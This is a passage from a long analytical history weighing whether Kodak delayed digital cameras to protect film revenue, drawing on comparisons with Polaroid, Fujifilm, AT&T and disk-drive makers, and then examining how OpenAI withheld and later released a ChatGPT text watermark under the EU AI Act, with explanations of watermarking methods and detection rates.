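Shih suggests three things that might have saved Kodak, none of which is an earlier digital camera. The company could have used its knowledge of chemistry and coating to make other materials, as Fujifilm did. It could have kept its chemical business, which became a major industrial company. Or it could have sold its declining businesses early, as IBM did with personal computers and disk drives, although this would have meant giving up billions of dollars in film profits.

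But Kodak might have gained more from an early start than its results in the 2000s suggest. Commoditization hurts companies that assemble a product more than those that make a part few others can make. Kodak led in sensors in the 1980s. If it had sold cameras in volume from the start, it might have learned to make sensors cheaply enough to supply other camera makers and, later, phone companies.

Shih thinks Kodak had little hope of building a sensor business, because semiconductors were too far from what it knew. But he credits Sony's success in sensors partly to having "jumped in early", which supports the case for starting sooner. Kodak probably had the money in the 1980s, since it could afford to buy Sterling Drug. By 2006 it relied on partners to mass-produce its newer sensors. It is uncertain whether a chemical company could have learned the business in time, and Kodak's losses on finished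 cameras do not show whether it could have.

An earlier start might also have led to a business built on sharing pictures, which Stephen Waybright believed was possible in the early 1990s. By early 2007, more than 50 million members could store pictures and share them with friends on Kodak Gallery, the company's online service, but Kodak used the site mainly to sell them prints, photo books and calendars. More experience would have helped only if Kodak had also been willing to seek income that did not depend on printing.

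## How far film revenue explains the delay: the reassessment of 2009–2025

By early 2009, three years before its bankruptcy, Kodak had lost nearly 80% of its workforce. Lucas and Goh (2009), in *Disruptive technology*, blamed the company's slow response to digital photography on its middle managers, its culture and a rigid bureaucracy. They wrote that Kodak had appointed one new chief executive after another, but its middle managers never learned to "think digitally".

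Management researchers call this inertia, meaning that a company's habits, skills and structure keep it doing what it already does. Inertia is easily confused with revenue protection because both make an established company slow. Managers who protect revenue hold back a product they expect would sell, while those affected by inertia may not recognize a good product, or may want to sell it but fail to get the organization to act. Inertia can therefore delay even a product that takes no sales from the company's other products.

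Lucas and Goh describe a struggle between employees who try to reorganize the company's people and skills around the new technology and those who rely on skills that once made the company successful but have become "core rigidities". Kodak's main laboratory had many chemists and few electrical engineers, so it had plenty of expertise that could become a rigidity.

Their paper extends Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive technologies, which tries to explain why well-run companies reject inventions that later overtake them. In this theory, a disruptive technology at first appeals mainly to the least profitable customers. A company that listens to its best customers will therefore reject it, and by the time those customers ask for it, newcomers are too far ahead to catch.

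Kodak fits Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation poorly. Its early digital customers were businesses and professionals who paid high prices, and it was spending heavily on electronics long before ordinary customers asked for digital pictures. The theory also did poorly in a wider test. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), researchers consulted experts on 77 cases from Christensen's books. Their later article, *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, reports that only seven cases matched both the theory's premises and its prediction. In almost 40% of the 77 cases, the established company lacked the ability to respond, so better incentives might not have helped.

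These results don't refute Lucas and Goh, who added culture and middle management to the theory because they thought it was incomplete. But Lucas and Goh studied only one company, which was already in trouble. Without a comparison, it is hard to know whether Kodak's middle managers were any more rigid than those at companies that survived.

Inertia is easier to see in Kodak's copier business, because copiers took no sales from film. Xerox rented its machines and charged by the copy. In their June 2022 draft, Vinokurova and Kapoor write that Kodak's senior managers first insisted on selling copiers outright, then limited production for fear of being left with expensive stock. Managers who were used to selling cheap products through dealers hesitated over a different business model.

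The 2025 version of their history makes the same events look more like prudence. Kodak entered the copier market gradually because it had 300 to 500 copier salespeople to Xerox's 13,500. By 1978 Kodak had more than half of the market for high-volume copiers, but by 1984 its share had fallen below 20% as IBM and Xerox responded. Either way, Kodak could be slow to build a business for reasons unrelated to film sales, so its slowness in digital photography alone does not show that it was protecting film.

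### What securities analysts noticed

Kodak's managers also had to satisfy investors, whom securities analysts advise on which shares to buy. *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change* (Benner, 2010) examined how analysts reacted to the digital products of Kodak and Polaroid, the instant-photography company. Benner read and coded 814 reports, totaling 8,166 pages, that analysts at five investment firms wrote between 1990 and 2001. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, summarizes the study in *Securities Analysts’ Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010).

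From 1990 to 1996 these analysts mentioned the Advanced Photo System, Kodak's new film format, 144 times and Photo CD 38 times. They never mentioned the DCS 100, Kodak's first digital camera for professionals, although Benner found 493 press articles about Kodak's new digital products in the same years. When the analysts raised their rating of Kodak's shares to "buy", they consistently cited film's performance. Benner's earlier study, *Financial market reactions following technological discontinuities* (2007), also found that analysts' reports largely left out the new technology.

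A chief executive who watched the share price would have learned that investors welcomed film products but not digital cameras. This could delay digital products even if nobody at Kodak feared losing film sales. Such a delay would still be partly an effect of film revenue, because investors had bought the shares for film profits and judged the company's news accordingly. An electronics company releasing the same camera would not have faced those expectations.

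The study shows what analysts wrote, but not whether Kodak changed its plans in response. Kodak launched the DCS anyway and sold it for years. The analysts had a fair reason to ignore the camera, since they were forecasting earnings and the DCS brought in very little.

Analysts' inattention may even have helped Kodak's digital researchers. Ty Govatos, the analyst who complained about losses in electronic photography, worked for a firm outside Benner's sample. In the same 1992 report, he wrote that most analysts "still refuse to believe" how much the work was costing. If he was right, most analysts gave Kodak no credit for its digital cameras but did not punish it for the losses.

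Analysts did not always want Kodak to stay with film, either. In 1985 several welcomed its move into biotechnology as overdue, and one said Kodak had neglected its other activities. When Kodak bought Sterling Drug in 1988, analysts thought the price far too high, and the shares fell 20% in the following months. Analysts objected to Sterling and to the electronic research largely because of cost.

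### Kodak's records and former managers

Vinokurova and Kapoor have done the most detailed research on Kodak's decisions. For their June 2022 draft, they interviewed 23 executives and technologists, who had spent an average of 23.7 years at the company. By a later draft, they had interviewed 27. They sent transcripts back to the interviewees to clear up ambiguities and compared their recollections with written records, including annual reports from 1958 to 2006, filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 1968 to 2012, speeches, organization charts and the employee newspaper. Interviewees also gave them technical reports, notes and forecasting models from their time at Kodak.

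A timeline built from this material lists 24 important decisions between 1972 and 2007. Five were changes of leadership, ten were product launches, and nine were reorganizations, or purchases or sales of businesses.

This is much better evidence than the retold anecdotes about Sasson's camera, but the method is more likely to find product launches than decisions to withhold a product. Vinokurova and Kapoor chose the decisions in their timeline mainly from annual letters to shareholders, where a company announces what it is selling and has little reason to mention what it turned down. The timeline therefore contains ten launches and no withheld products. Interviews could fill such gaps. Fisher's search for a buyer, for example, came up in the interviews but not in the annual reports.

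George Fisher is the only former Kodak chief executive among the study's 23 interviewees. They do not include the three people who ran the company from 1972 to 1993, when it made its most disputed decisions. They include Willy Shih, who had already defended Kodak's record in MIT Sloan Management Review, but not Stephen Waybright, who disagreed with him. The study's conclusion is therefore not fully independent of Shih's view.

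Vinokurova and Kapoor also tested the idea that Kodak could not stop thinking of itself as a film company. They tracked how Kodak described its business in the annual filings required of American companies, which can be penalized for false descriptions. They argued that the many revisions show a company searching for a new identity. But nearly all of the revisions came after 1993. From 1971 to 1987 Kodak made only two minor changes, one of which replaced "photographic" with "imaging". The filings are therefore good evidence that Kodak was flexible under Fisher and later chief executives, but not that it was flexible when it shelved Sasson's camera and left a camera out of its still-video line.

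### How the conclusion changed

According to the June 2022 draft, managers "sought to postpone the transition to digital technology in their most profitable markets". The next draft reports "limited evidence of inertia" and extensive efforts to renew the company. In the history published in 2025, Vinokurova and Kapoor conclude that Kodak's decline "cannot be solely attributed to fear of cannibalization" or to rigid routines, although both probably influenced some decisions.

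The published version also leaves out both the sentence about postponing and Douglass Harvey's remark that he hoped Sasson would fail. The researchers don't explain these changes. They may have decided the evidence was too weak, or had less room for digital photography in a paper that also covers copiers and drugs. A later draft did correct the date of C.E.K. Mees's remark about displacing film.

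The emphasis changed more than the claim did. The word "solely" rules out only the view that fear of cannibalization explains the whole delay, so someone who thinks it explains most of the delay could accept the 2025 conclusion. The sentence about postponing is also milder in context, since the draft says that managers delayed because they had no clear plan for making money from digital products. That explanation combines revenue protection with the lack of a profitable business model.

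The 2025 history describes three difficulties rather than a single cause. Kodak's managers compared every new business with film's exceptional record, they could not tell when a new market would grow or who would compete in it, and investors objected to the large costs in the meantime. The later draft adds what Kapoor and a colleague, Ron Adner, call the "illusion of resilience". Film sales kept growing through the 1990s while digital cameras lost money, so each year's results seemed to confirm that Kodak had no need to hurry.

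Comparing a new business's margin with film's resembles worrying about cannibalization, but the two have different consequences. Suppose a copier business would earn 10 a year and take nothing from film, which earns 100. Kodak would be 10 better off with copiers. Managers who reject copiers because the margin is too low are applying the wrong standard, unless they have a better use for the money. In the earlier worked example, by contrast, rejecting the digital product was more profitable as long as no rival could launch one.

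Kodak also judged copiers and drugs against film's profits, although neither threatened film sales. High profit expectations could therefore have held back digital cameras even without any fear of cannibalizing film. But those expectations also came from film's high margins. A company used to the thin margins of consumer electronics would have been less disappointed by a digital camera's profits.

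### Late products and a failed company

The 2025 conclusion and the deleted sentence from 2022 could both be right, because the first is about why Kodak declined and the second is about why it wanted digital photography to come later. People often treat the reasons for Kodak's late products and the reasons for its bankruptcy as the same.

In the popular account, Kodak delayed digital cameras because it feared for its film sales, and the delay led to its bankruptcy. Each of these two causal claims needs its own evidence, and Kodak's later bankruptcy does not support either one. Even if managers withheld a good camera purely to protect film, Kodak could have failed because nobody earned much from cameras and its film factories were expensive to shrink.

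Protecting film revenue might even have kept Kodak alive longer. In the worked example, each year of delay was worth 20 to the company as long as it had no rival. Bringing digital photography forward by five years would also have brought forward the fall in the film profits that paid for Kodak's research. The delay would have been a mistake only if Kodak had given up something more valuable, such as a strong business in sensors or online pictures.

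Kodak tried to delay the change to digital photography in some markets and also spent heavily to prepare for it. These efforts were consistent, because a company that expects to lose its main income has good reason to do both.

### Two other film companies

Polaroid made its money from instant film, so it faced a similar choice. In *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (2000), Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti describe a company that was good at digital technology but could not accept a business without something like film. Polaroid had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by the early 1990s but did not bring one to market until 1996, when dozens of competitors were already selling cameras. According to one employee, when developers presented products with a 38% margin, senior managers asked why they should want that when film brought 70%.

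That question is better evidence about motive than most of what survives from Kodak. Many electronics companies would have wanted a 38% margin, so if the forecast was realistic, Polaroid was turning down a profit that looked small only in comparison with film. But the managers may also have doubted the forecast, and Kodak's later results suggest that this doubt would have been justified.

In 1997 Polaroid's chief executive, Gary DiCamillo, expected revenue from digital photography but was "not sure about profit". He thought printers might still follow the razor-and-blades model, and said that without a consumable "the business model falls apart". Kodak's managers were looking for a new consumable for the same reason, and both companies came to hope that people would print their digital pictures. Sony and Canon, which had no film business to replace, sold cameras without waiting to find a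 consumable. Polaroid's similar reasoning makes it more likely that film income influenced Kodak's choices.

Companies that protect film do not always fail. Polaroid declared bankruptcy in 2001, but Fujifilm protected film and survived.

*Lessons From Kodak's S-Curve Problems* (Kastelle, 2012) quotes a column in *The Economist*, according to which Fujifilm and Kodak both realized in the 1980s that photography would become digital, and both invested in the technology while continuing to take profits from film. Vinokurova and Kapoor found that the two companies also spent similar shares of their sales on research. Fujifilm survived even though it had as much reason as Kodak to protect film.

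The difference was largely in what else Fujifilm sold. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *What's Wrong with This Picture*, Fujifilm applied its knowledge of making film to flat-panel screens, drugs and cosmetics. Christian Terwiesch, a Wharton professor, says a company in this position can either serve the same need with a new technology or use its existing technology to serve other needs. Kodak took the first approach with digital cameras, and Fujifilm took the second with screens and cosmetics.

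Kodak had also tried the second strategy when it bought Sterling Drug to make use of the 500,000 chemical compounds from Kodak's own film research. By 1991 the health division supplied 26% of Kodak's earnings. But Kodak had borrowed to buy Sterling at 62% above its earlier share price, which raised Kodak's debt from 35% to more than half of its capital. The cost of the debt made it hard to keep investing in drugs, and Fisher sold the business.

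Fujifilm was not alone in thinking of using film chemistry in other products, so that idea does not explain why it survived and Kodak did not. Fujifilm may have chosen better products, paid less for them or had better luck. It was also a much smaller company, with at most 81,000 employees, so it had less income to replace. The two companies differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate one cause. But Fujifilm also profited from film and saw digital photography coming, and it avoided bankruptcy, so protecting film revenue was not enough by itself to cause Kodak's.

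### A working device held back

A case from telephone history shows a company protecting its revenue by withholding technology that was ready. In *Suppressing Innovation* (1993), the historian Mark Clark reports that Clarence Hickman, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had developed a good magnetic recorder by the mid-1930s. One version could answer a telephone and record a message. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, did not offer the machine to its customers.

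According to Clark, managers feared that people would telephone less if they knew that the other person could record them. Businesses might prefer letters for delicate negotiations, and callers might avoid private subjects. The recorder would have made calls less attractive, which threatened AT&T's income as directly as cannibalization would. It was not quite cannibalization, since nobody would buy a recorder instead of making a call.

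Immature technology is a poor explanation here because the machine worked, and German companies were selling magnetic recorders by the mid-1930s. Clark also had company records from the time, so the account does not depend on what an engineer remembered decades later. Competition was unlikely to force AT&T to act because the company did not allow customers to connect other companies' equipment to its lines. This kept p, the chance of a rival launch, close to zero for an answering machine.

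Sasson's camera had almost none of these features. It took unrecognizable or very coarse pictures, no electronics company was selling anything comparable to photographers, and Kodak could not stop Sony or Canon from developing their own cameras. The printing service that Waybright wanted to open to the public in 1993 is closer to the AT&T case, because Kodak already had a working printing centre and no established competitor. However, no available document shows a Kodak manager turning the proposal down because of film.

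AT&T's managers may also have been wrong about their own interests. An answering machine lets a caller leave a message when nobody is home, and the message can prompt a return call. A company can sincerely believe that withholding a product will protect its revenue and still lose revenue as a result.

### Evidence from many companies

Case studies can show that managers worried about cannibalization, but not how much difference the worry made. To measure that, researchers need an industry in which many companies faced the same choice, some already selling the old product and others new to the market.

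Rebecca Henderson studied the photolithographic aligner industry in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation* (1993). Aligners are machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and the industry went through several generations of technology in which new firms overtook old ones. Henderson compared two reasons why established firms fall behind. They may invest too little in a radical innovation because of the replacement effect, or they may invest and do the work badly.

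Henderson found support for both explanations. Established firms put more effort than newcomers into incremental improvements, as the economic theory predicts. But when they attempted radical innovations, their research was significantly less productive than newcomers' research. Measuring only how late they were would not have distinguished unwilling firms from incapable ones.

Kodak's early sensors were ahead of Sony's, which suggests that the company was capable of the research. It was weaker at making sensors cheaply in large numbers and at building businesses that worked differently from film. If Henderson's result applies to Kodak at all, it applies more to those later stages than to the research.

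Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, quantifies the effect of cannibalization among makers of computer hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998, when desktop computers changed from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami concludes that cannibalization can explain at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established firms and newcomers.

An earlier draft, Igami (2013), gives a figure of 51% and describes the data and method in detail. Igami compiled 1,378 yearly records of individual firms from *DISK/TREND Reports*, a trade publication that had followed the world's disk drive makers for more than two decades. Across five generations of drives, only about half of the major established firms ever moved to the next size, and those that did moved about two years later than newcomers.

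Igami could not observe why a firm waited, so the study inferred the reasons in three steps. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would replace an old drive with a new one, and therefore how much of its own business a firm would lose by launching the smaller drive. Igami then estimated production costs and calculated what each firm would earn with any number of competitors. Finally, Igami modeled firms as looking ahead and deciding each year whether to keep the old product, add the new one or leave the industry, and estimated the development costs that best explained the firms' actual decisions, with separate costs for established firms and newcomers.

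Once the model reproduced the industry's history reasonably well, Igami could change one motive at a time and run it again. In one simulation, established firms ignored the harm a new drive would do to their old sales. They innovated sooner, and Igami attributes the share of the gap that disappeared to cannibalization. As a rough illustration, if the gap were a two-year delay, removing 57% of it would leave about ten months.

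Established firms were slower than newcomers even though two other forces should have made them faster. They had a strong motive to preempt rivals, because fewer competitors meant higher profits, and Igami estimated that innovation cost them substantially less than it cost newcomers. He suggests that much of what researchers had called inertia may have been a reasonable response to cannibalization.

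The figure depends on a model that assumes firms correctly anticipate how the industry will develop and choose what is most profitable. Managers who were slow out of habit should appear in it as having high innovation costs, but Igami found low ones. However, if the model overestimated how much old business a new drive would destroy, it would wrongly attribute some of their slowness to cannibalization.

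The 57% describes a gap between established firms and newcomers, so it does not measure how much of Kodak's delay was due to film. For much of Kodak's history, there was no such gap in cameras. Newcomers did not sell an electronic snapshot camera in the 1970s either, and in the 1990s Kodak was ahead of most of them. The smaller disk drives were also ready for ordinary buyers soon after they appeared, unlike digital cameras.

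Cannibalization could, in one respect, have had a stronger effect at Kodak than at the disk drive makers Igami studied. A disk drive maker that launched a new drive lost sales of an old one, whereas Kodak stood to lose the sale of a film camera and all the film its owner would have bought. Igami's result shows that cannibalization can delay companies considerably even when they face many competitors and have the skills to act. Protecting film revenue is therefore a serious explanation wherever Kodak did lag behind companies that didn't sell film.

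### The explanations period by period

The test in the table below, introduced at the beginning of this history, is whether a company with the same technology but no film business would have sold the product. The table divides the 1980s at 1986, when Canon began selling an electronic still camera, and separates cameras from film formats and printing in the 1990s because Kodak treated them differently. The judgement for 1986 to 1989 is the least certain because nobody has published Kodak's reasons from the time.

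| Period | What was technically possible | What Kodak did | What companies without film did | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1978 | A portable camera with 10,000 black-and-white pixels, viewed on a television | Built and patented it, but did not sell it | Cromemco sold a cruder camera as a computer accessory; nobody sold one for snapshots | Technical immaturity |
| 1979–1985 | Electronic cameras with about 280,000 pixels, too expensive for most amateurs | Sold a high-speed camera to industry and showed a television viewer for film | Sony announced a consumer camera but could not deliver it | Technical immaturity, although film influenced what Kodak designed for amateurs |
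| 1986–1989 | Still-video cameras with 380,000 pixels; expensive digital cameras with over a million | Sold industrial cameras and still-video equipment, but no still-video camera | Canon and Sony sold still-video cameras, mostly to businesses | Technical immaturity for amateurs; possibly revenue protection for professionals |
| 1990–1999, cameras | Digital cameras for professionals, then for computer owners | Sold its own from 1991 and made Apple's from 1994 | Apple sold Kodak's camera; dozens of electronics companies entered by 1998 | Little delay to explain; high prices and limited demand kept sales low |
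| 1990–1999, film formats and printing | Scanned film, and remote printing of digital pictures | Launched Photo CD and a new film format; did not open its printing centre to the public in 1993 | Philips helped to develop Photo CD; online printing had no established competitors in 1993 | Revenue protection, more clearly for the film format and printing than for Photo CD |
| 2000–2012 | Good, cheap digital cameras, then camera phones | Led the American camera market in 2004 and 2005, but made almost no money from cameras | Canon and Sony sold more cameras worldwide; Apple launched the iPhone | No withheld camera; thin margins and the cost of shrinking film explain the losses |

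## OpenAI's text watermark, withheld and then released under EU law, 2022–2026

By about 2023, OpenAI had a tool for recognizing text written by ChatGPT, but did not release it. OpenAI announced a similar tool in October 2026, two months after European law began requiring AI companies to mark generated text. The case resembles AT&T's answering machine more than Sasson's camera, because the earlier tool apparently worked and OpenAI had evidence that releasing it might make people use ChatGPT less.

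Unlike AT&T's customers, who had almost no other telephone company to turn to, ChatGPT's users could easily switch to another chatbot. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to delay its watermark, since a rival could attract users by leaving its own text unmarked, whereas it had given Kodak a reason to launch a digital camera.

### How a text watermark works

The tool relied on a text watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that software can later recognize. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then uses a random number to choose one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would do. A watermark uses a secret key to influence many small choices like this one.

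In the simplest kind of text watermark, the program uses the key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest, then slightly raises the probability of the favoured ones. The split changes from word to word, so no word is always favoured. The text reads normally and contains no hidden characters, but anyone with the key can reconstruct each split and count the favoured tokens.

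Suppose each word in unmarked text has a one-in-two chance of being favoured. A person who writes 200 words will use about 100 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. If a passage has 130, its score is (130 − 100)/√50, or about 4.2 standard deviations above the average. Unmarked text would reach 130 about once in 75,000 passages.

A detector also needs a threshold. Its false-positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that it wrongly reports as marked. In this example, reporting every passage with at least 117 favoured words gives a rate of 1%. Longer passages are easier to judge. If 65% of the words are favoured, as in the passage above, the score is 3 for 100 words and 6 for 400. Predictable text is harder to judge because the model has few plausible words to choose from. After "2 + 2 =" it can sensibly write only "4", so arithmetic, short factual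 answers and much computer code carry a faint mark or none.

Favouring some words slightly changes what the model writes. Other methods leave the probabilities alone and use the key to generate the random numbers. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* traces Claude's method to a scheme that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sketched while working at OpenAI in 2022. Aaronson's scheme gives each candidate token a keyed random number, adds the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. The detector checks whether the chosen tokens have higher keyed numbers than chance would produce. The drawback is that identical prompts tend to get identical responses, because the key replaces all the randomness.

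OpenAI's 2026 method, textGrain, keeps some of that randomness, as *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) explains. For each token, the program uses the key to sort the vocabulary into groups, fill a table with random numbers, and select one of the table's columns. The table has one row per group and several columns. The program makes groups with high numbers in the selected column more likely, picks a group, and then picks a word from it according to the model's own probabilities. Each group's probability, averaged over the columns, must equal its original probability.

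Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are the only candidates, at 50% each, and the table has two columns. The program might raise "grey" to 70% in one column and lower it to 30% in the other, so that it still appears half the time overall. An "entropy budget" limits how much of the model's randomness the key can determine. The key determines about 12% of it in this example, and would determine all of it if "grey" were set to 100% and 0%. A smaller budget leaves more variety between responses but makes the watermark harder to detect.

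### The tool OpenAI did not release

In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had debated the watermark internally for about two years and had had the tool ready for about a year. The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* summarizes the report. Internal documents described the tool as "99.9% effective", given enough text, and OpenAI had found no effect on the quality of ChatGPT's writing. The 99.9% figure means little without a passage length and a false-positive rate, because any detector can catch nearly all watermarked text if its makers accept enough false alarms.

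In April 2023 OpenAI commissioned a survey in which people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. The same month it surveyed ChatGPT users, almost 30% of whom said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks "and a rival didn't". The Verge reports this figure but omits the condition about a rival, which appears in the Journal's full sentence, quoted in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024). Sixty-nine percent of ChatGPT users expected detection to lead to false accusations.

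Because the question assumed that a competitor would not watermark its text, the figure estimates how many users might drift to that competitor, not how many object to watermarks. It doesn't measure how much less they would use ChatGPT. If 30% of users with average habits each cut their use by a tenth, total use would fall by 3%, but if they all left, it would fall by 30%. Answers to a hypothetical question are also a poor guide to what users would do. But OpenAI asked the question, so it knew that it might lose users if it were the only company to mark its text. Such a loss would be a form of what AI researchers call an alignment tax.

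The Journal also reported that some people at OpenAI suggested trying methods that were "potentially less controversial among users but unproven". An unproven method would have been a strange replacement if their main worry had been the tool's technical weaknesses. These suggestions don't establish why senior managers held the tool back, but together with the survey they are better evidence of motive than most of what survives from Kodak.

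OpenAI gave other reasons in public. A spokesperson told TechCrunch (2024) that the method was "technically promising", but that bad actors could get around it and that it might disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers. The company added in a blog post that the watermark survived limited changes, including paraphrasing, but not heavier rewriting.

The watermark is weak against rewriting, but that is not much of a reason to withhold it, because many people who pass off ChatGPT's text as their own will not bother to rewrite it. Willison makes a stronger objection. Several companies offer capable chatbots, so a determined cheat can choose one that doesn't mark its text. If only one company adds a watermark, it puts itself at a disadvantage without stopping the cheating. If he is right, the tool worked but was of limited use until competitors had one too. Even a company with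 no users to lose might have doubted the benefit, so this explanation is separate from both technical immaturity and revenue protection.

Most of the evidence of harm to non-native speakers comes from detectors that look for signs of machine writing in unmarked text. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain in *Watermarks Without Verification* that these detectors wrongly flag non-native writers more often because they treat a limited vocabulary as a sign of machine writing. The finding does not directly apply to watermark detectors, which look for a key. But even an accurate detector could harm people who use ChatGPT to improve their English, if their teachers or employers treat any use of it as cheating.

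OpenAI released its own style-based detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. It was therefore willing to publish an inaccurate detector at about the time it was developing one that apparently worked well. The experience may also have made it more cautious about false accusations.

### Google's test on Gemini users

Google began marking text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024 with a method called SynthID-Text. It also released the method as open-source software and described it in *Nature*, as The Decoder reported. At each step, SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and gives each a value that depends on the key and the preceding tokens. It then chooses among the candidates by a knockout tournament, in which the higher value wins. More rounds produce a stronger mark. The detector tests a passage by averaging the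 values of its tokens.

Google tested the watermark on live users by comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for marked and unmarked text across nearly 20 million responses. It found no significant difference. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the test itself, published only totals, and used a setting in which a marked response should, by design, be as good as an unmarked one.

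Nemecek and colleagues' own experiment gives some independent support. They applied the public version of SynthID-Text to two models that anyone can download. For 500 general prompts, they used another language model to compare marked and unmarked answers. It rated most pairs as ties, and the marked answers had overall win rates of 50.1% and 51.5%. On 364 programming problems, the watermark made no measurable difference to one model's success rate and lowered the other's from 63.8% to 60.7%.

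Poor writing quality is therefore not a convincing reason for OpenAI to have withheld its tool, which is consistent with the company's own findings. But Google's test measured whether people liked individual responses, not whether they would leave for a chatbot that didn't mark its text, which was the question in OpenAI's survey. Google also took a smaller commercial risk than a company that gives teachers a detector. When Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September 2026, no public tool could check text for Gemini's mark, so students had little reason to avoid Gemini.

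Google is still the closest equivalent to Kodak's rivals that sold no film. It had chatbot users to lose, but it earned most of its income from advertising. It was marking Gemini's text at scale while OpenAI was marking none of ChatGPT's. The technology was therefore ready by 2024 for marking text, though perhaps not for accusing anyone of cheating.

### Article 50 and the response to Claude's watermark

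Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide generative AI to ensure that its output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, the marking methods must be effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and a breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Systems launched before that date have a transition period.

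About 190 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply with the EU law. The code exempts passages of fewer than 200 tokens, according to the United Nations University. A study for the European Commission (2026) had called existing techniques for marking text promising, with a qualification.

The law made it expensive for OpenAI to leave its text unmarked in the EU. It also required rivals there to mark theirs, so the 2023 survey's condition, that rivals left their text unmarked, largely no longer applied. EU users who disliked watermarks would have fewer services to switch to.

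Anthropic announced in August 2026 that every new Claude model would mark its text with a version of SynthID-Text. The mark would apply worldwide, and users could not turn it off. Many people objected. Some expected the mark to spoil computer code, and others thought it would identify them. Nemecek and colleagues cite a report in the business press that people were cancelling their subscriptions. CREATe describes complaints from small businesses and online communities that Anthropic might be going further than the law requires.

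Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on quality and carries no information about the user. Nemecek and colleagues consider both claims consistent with published research on the method, but outsiders cannot check them. A company that gave each customer a different key could find out who had generated a text by seeing which key matched, and outsiders could not tell it was doing this. The researchers argue that users assumed the worst partly because Anthropic had given them no way to test its claims.

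The cancellations suggest that the risk OpenAI's survey found was real, but without a count, the loss could be closer to 0.3% of users or to 30%. Anthropic still extended the watermark. In early December 2026, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with marked text, including several from before August. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes certain settings. Anthropic had also opened its detector to eligible organizations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers.

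Anthropic said in August that it did not yet have a durable way to limit its watermark by region and would keep looking at alternatives. Its worldwide marking therefore does not prove that it was more willing than OpenAI to lose users.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI told users in August 2026 that it planned to extend its marking to text, but Information Age noted that it had not said how or when. OpenAI gave details on 5 October. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI would add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for people in the EU, on all plans, "over the coming weeks". Businesses anywhere in the world that build products on OpenAI's models could turn it on immediately for some models, but it would be off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organizations could apply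 to use the detector.

The option for businesses was therefore available from October. The announcement gave no completion date for ChatGPT and Codex, so it does not show how much of their text in the EU was watermarked by December.

The table compares OpenAI's results with those of Nemecek and colleagues for the public version of SynthID-Text. Both use a false-positive rate of 1%, but the models and subjects differ, so the comparison is only rough.

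| Method and text | Marked passages detected at 200 tokens | At 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain, psychology | about 80% | about 95% |
| SynthID-Text, answers to general prompts | 39% | 56% to 59% |

OpenAI reported "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. For computer code, Nemecek and colleagues found that detection of SynthID-Text was only slightly better than guessing. This matters for Codex, which mainly writes code. Editing also weakens the mark. OpenAI's detection rate was 17% when 25% of the words had changed.

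At OpenAI's rates, a school or university using the detector would make some false accusations. Suppose a university checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, 100 of which come unaltered from ChatGPT. The detector would flag about 80 of those and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so about one accusation in ten would be false. If people had edited the 100 passages and the detector flagged only 17, the same 9 errors would make up about a third of the accusations. A stricter threshold would reduce the errors but miss more of the marked passages.

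Detection is more reliable on longer texts. The 80% figure is for the shortest passages that the code of practice covers, roughly 150 words. If textGrain's score grows with length as the simple count of favoured words does, OpenAI's figures imply a detection rate of 99.9% at between 600 and 750 tokens, or about 450 to 560 words. The two methods could therefore be equally good, even though the earlier documents gave a rate of 99.9% and the 2026 figure is 80%. A short student essay may be long enough for reliable detection if the student has not changed much of it.

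Part of the weakness comes from the choice of method. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain, in its default form, is harder to detect than Aaronson's method when the text is very predictable or people have edited it heavily. If the chance that the model picks anything other than the most likely word falls from 10% to 1%, the best detector needs a passage roughly 10 times as long to find Aaronson's mark, but roughly 100 times as long to find textGrain's. Aaronson's method would lose this advantage with a simpler detector that just adds up the scores. They also show that OpenAI's detector is not the most efficient possible, so a better one could miss fewer long passages without any change to the marks.

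### Why in 2026, and why only in the EU

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. The figures support this description when the goal is to prove that a particular person used ChatGPT. They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI was waiting for the technology to improve.

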